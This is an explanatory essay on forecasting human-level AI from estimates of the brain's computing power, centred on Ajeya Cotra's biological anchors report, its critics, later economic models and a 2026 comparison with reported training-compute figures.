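A machine doesn't have to be a copy of a particular person to do human work, and AI companies train artificial neural networks instead. Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict how much computation it will take to train a network that can do human work, and when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known of these forecasts, from 2020, gave a median date of about 2050, which now looks too late, partly because training methods have improved much faster than the forecast assumed.

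### Turn a rate into a total

An estimate in FLOP/s gives the speed a computer needs to run a finished system. During training, a computer adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, over a huge number of examples. We therefore measure the computation needed for training as a total in FLOP, which a slower computer can reach by working longer.

The simplest way to get from one to the other is to treat a person's upbringing as the brain's training:

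1. Take the brain's rate. Carlsmith's best guess is 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. Multiply by the time a person takes to become a skilled adult. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds.
3. The result is 10^24 FLOP.

An H100 chip, at its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, would need about 30 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need 28 hours. Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 30 years.

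Human-level AI could take more or less computation than the lifetime figure. A better learning method than the brain's could need less. But a newborn's brain already has an evolved layout and learning rules that nobody knows how to write down, and a computer with a worse method can perform 10^24 operations and learn much less than a person. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the lifetime figure. PaLM was well short of human ability on most tasks.

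### The six biological anchors

According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020) shared the report that September in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that it might contain errors. The report forecasts when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model could still be worse than people at some things.

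Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much computation this would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
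| Genome | As powerful as a brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As powerful as a brain, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As powerful as a brain, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

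The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the plain product of 10^24. Epoch AI gives the anchor's starting point as about 10^27. *Open Thread 422* on Alexander's blog quotes an allowance of about 2.5 orders of magnitude from Cotra, which would explain most of the increase from 10^24 to 10^27. Cotra considered 10^27 too low because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That figure would also have implied a substantial chance that the computation behind AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, was already enough for transformative AI.

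The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. The calculation for each has five steps:

1. Assume that the model performs about as many operations as a brain in each "subjective second". This is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or three to four words of text.
2. Work out the number of parameters from the ratio of parameters to operations in existing networks.
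3. Estimate how many examples a network of that size needs, based on how this number has grown with the size of past networks.
4. Multiply by the horizon length, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This gives the training time in subjective seconds.
5. Multiply by the operations per subjective second.

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that plans a company's strategy might wait months. Each thousandfold increase in this delay, called the horizon, raises the median estimate of training compute about 300-fold.

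Even the short-horizon anchor assumes that machines learn much more slowly than people. At 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, its 10^32 FLOP amounts to 10^17 seconds of experience, or about three billion years, whereas a person needs about 30 years.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each performed as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total of 10^41 FLOP over a billion years works out to about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal. It excludes the computation needed to simulate their environment.

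The genome anchor is a way to approximate evolution with less computation. The genome holds 0.8 gigabytes, so the network would have fewer than a billion parameters, but each training example would be several years of experience.

### From operations to a date

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount, using three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
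- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

Together, these trends multiply the training a developer can afford by about 8,000 per decade until they reach their limits. Combined with the weighted anchors, they gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) puts the original probability by 2036 at roughly 15%.

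The forecast date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 8,000-fold growth per decade, an error of a factor of 100 shifts the lifetime anchor by only about five years. The shift is larger for the horizon anchors, because a more powerful network also has more parameters and needs more data. But Cotra named the horizon length, which ranges from one to a billion subjective seconds, as the largest source of uncertainty. A more accurate count of synapses would therefore have improved the forecast very little.

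### Do brain comparisons constrain AI?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky called forecasting human-level AI from the brain's computation "the trick that never works". His main objection was that the number of operations in a brain doesn't determine how many a different design would need. He argued that a better understanding of intelligence could reduce the computation needed to build it, and that people might fail with any amount if they didn't understand it well enough.

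*Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute, summarises two more of Yudkowsky's arguments. The first is that Moravec's earlier forecasts went wrong because they included only the compute needed to run a mind, not the compute needed to train it. The second is that new methods will probably bring AI sooner than a forecast based on existing methods predicts. Yudkowsky did suggest, reluctantly, that the right anchor for training compute is somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. But that range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, or 17 orders of magnitude, so it does very little to narrow down when AI will arrive.

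In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful, because he uses it to set limits on when human-level AI will arrive rather than to find the exact date. Some physical process produced human intelligence, so a developer who could repeat that process would not need a better design.

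This argument works best for upper limits. Evolution found the human brain by trial and error, so a search on that scale could plausibly find something similar, given a suitable environment and assuming evolution wasn't exceptionally lucky. The lifetime figure is a much weaker limit, because it assumes a learning method as good as the one people are born with. Neither figure sets a lower limit, since a completely different design might need much less computation. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the anchors don't determine which methods will work or how soon someone will find them. They are still a reasonable response to claims that human-level AI would take an impossible amount of computation.

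David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main criticism was of the report's ecumenical approach, which gives some weight to every hypothesis. The weights are personal judgements and largely determine the result, so the approach is less cautious than it seems. If Cotra had put all the weight on the lifetime anchor, the forecast would have been decades earlier.

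### Later models that build on the same idea

Economic models of AI need separate figures for the computation used to train AI and to run it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI could change the economy, and cites work by Moravec and Cotra as the inspiration for its account of automation. In the model, the amount of computation used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the amount available for running AI determines how much automated labour there is for each task. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s, such as Carlsmith's, are relevant to the amount of labour because they suggest how much computation it takes to match one worker.

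GATE measures computation in "effective" FLOP, which count an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra hardware. The GATE paper acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, although an improvement may help large models more than small ones. The model also leaves out data availability.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality could exist. In one approach, Shiller projects the supply of AI chips, assumes a share will go to such systems, and converts that share into a number of individuals. A million chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each could match the computation of a million brains by Carlsmith's best guess, or from 10,000 to 100 million across his full range.

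Shiller's other approach estimates demand for each use, such as virtual friends and secretaries. Together, the two approaches suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, though these numbers are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He expects demand rather than computing power to be the main limit, so an error in the brain figure may affect the forecast less than the chip calculation suggests.

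### Check the forecast against 2026

In his 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra's report with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from larger training runs, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He writes that most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use for training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

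backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model improves by trial and error. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The figure of 10^26 is therefore an upper limit for most Claude models but not necessarily for the best ones.

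A training run of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the lifetime product of 10^24. Cotra's lifetime median is 100 times larger than that run, the short-horizon median is a million times larger, and the evolution anchor is 10^15 times larger. At first sight, this suggests that nearly all of the anchors were much too high.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP can't be compared directly with the anchors, because the anchors are based on the algorithms of 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Over six years, that makes 10^26 FLOP equivalent to 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime median and only about 20 times below the short-horizon median. At the rate Cotra assumed, the same run would be equivalent to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The conversion is rough, because it assumes a constant rate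 that nobody has measured over the whole period, but the 10,000-fold difference helps to explain why the forecast was too late.

The figure also covers only the training of each model, not the many experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for that research. The final training run is like a lifetime, and the experiments before it are more like evolution.

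At the end of 2026, the best models can do things that very few people can. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. Success in these fields makes it hard to believe that AI needs anything like 10^37 FLOP to become transformative. It doesn't show that the same models could replace people in every job. It also doesn't settle whether they meet Cotra's definition, because that concerns their effect on the world, which takes time to appear.

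Other recent data show why training computation is a poor measure of ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning can evidently add a lot of ability without improving text prediction.

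Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of ability have not sped up to match. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80% of AI progress, in which case a forecaster who extrapolates only the size of training runs would miss most of the progress.

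### How a language model writes one word at a time

Language models also combine serial output with parallel work. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model uses 10^11 parameters for each token, called its active parameters. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. This excludes comparing the token with earlier text, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

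At 160 words a minute, the pace of a talk, the model writes about 3.6 tokens per second and performs 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The text carries about 13 bits per second, so each bit takes about 5 × 10^10 operations. A slow output can require a lot of arithmetic, as with the chess program's moves.

Most of that arithmetic happens in parallel. If the model has 100 layers, each layer has to wait for the one before it, but the computer can do most of the roughly two billion operations within a layer at the same time. Similarly, each of the brain's conscious steps contains about 40 neural steps. A long chain of reasoning needs many passes through the model, or many conscious steps in the brain.

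The likeness ends there in several respects:

- **Learning.** A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it writes, but a brain's synapses change as it works.
- **Other work.** The model does all of its arithmetic to produce the next token. Much of the brain's activity controls the body or processes sights and sounds that never affect what the person says.
- **Experience.** A person who read three words per second, day and night, for 30 years would read about 3 billion words. Developers train large language models on trillions.
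- **Flow of signals.** In a standard model, signals pass through the layers once per token, in one direction. The brain's signals also loop back continuously, even when the person is silent.

The model uses about 1,400 times fewer operations per second than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Given the differences between the model and the brain, we can't conclude that the brain wastes its additional operations. The example also provides no evidence that the model is conscious, because it compares only how each system produces its output.

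### Could emulation come first?

A faithful emulation of a person would be a human-level machine, so a forecast needs to consider whether someone will build one before training produces human-level AI.

Computing power is not the main reason to doubt it. A simple time-based emulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s, so running it for a year would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over three times the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. An event-driven version might need only about 10^23 FLOP. Developers already run computations this large, although an emulation would also need far more memory and communication.

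The data are much further away. Even if a ten-year imaging project with 30,000 electron microscopes began in 2027, it would finish in 2037, and researchers would still have to work out the wiring and the neurons' behaviour. They would also want to test the method on smaller animals before using it on a person. The range of AI forecasts Alexander describes starts in the late 2020s, so emulation could come first only if someone started spending heavily on brain scanning very soon and AI arrived near the end of that range or later.

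Better AI could speed up the analysis, but somebody would still have to cut, stain and image the tissue. The more emulation depends on very capable AI, the less likely it is to come first. Partial success in neuroscience could also speed up AI development, because developers could apply a useful principle learned from a mapped circuit without emulating a whole brain. On current estimates, trained AI will very probably reach human level before anyone emulates a human brain, unless governments restrict AI training or progress stalls for many years.
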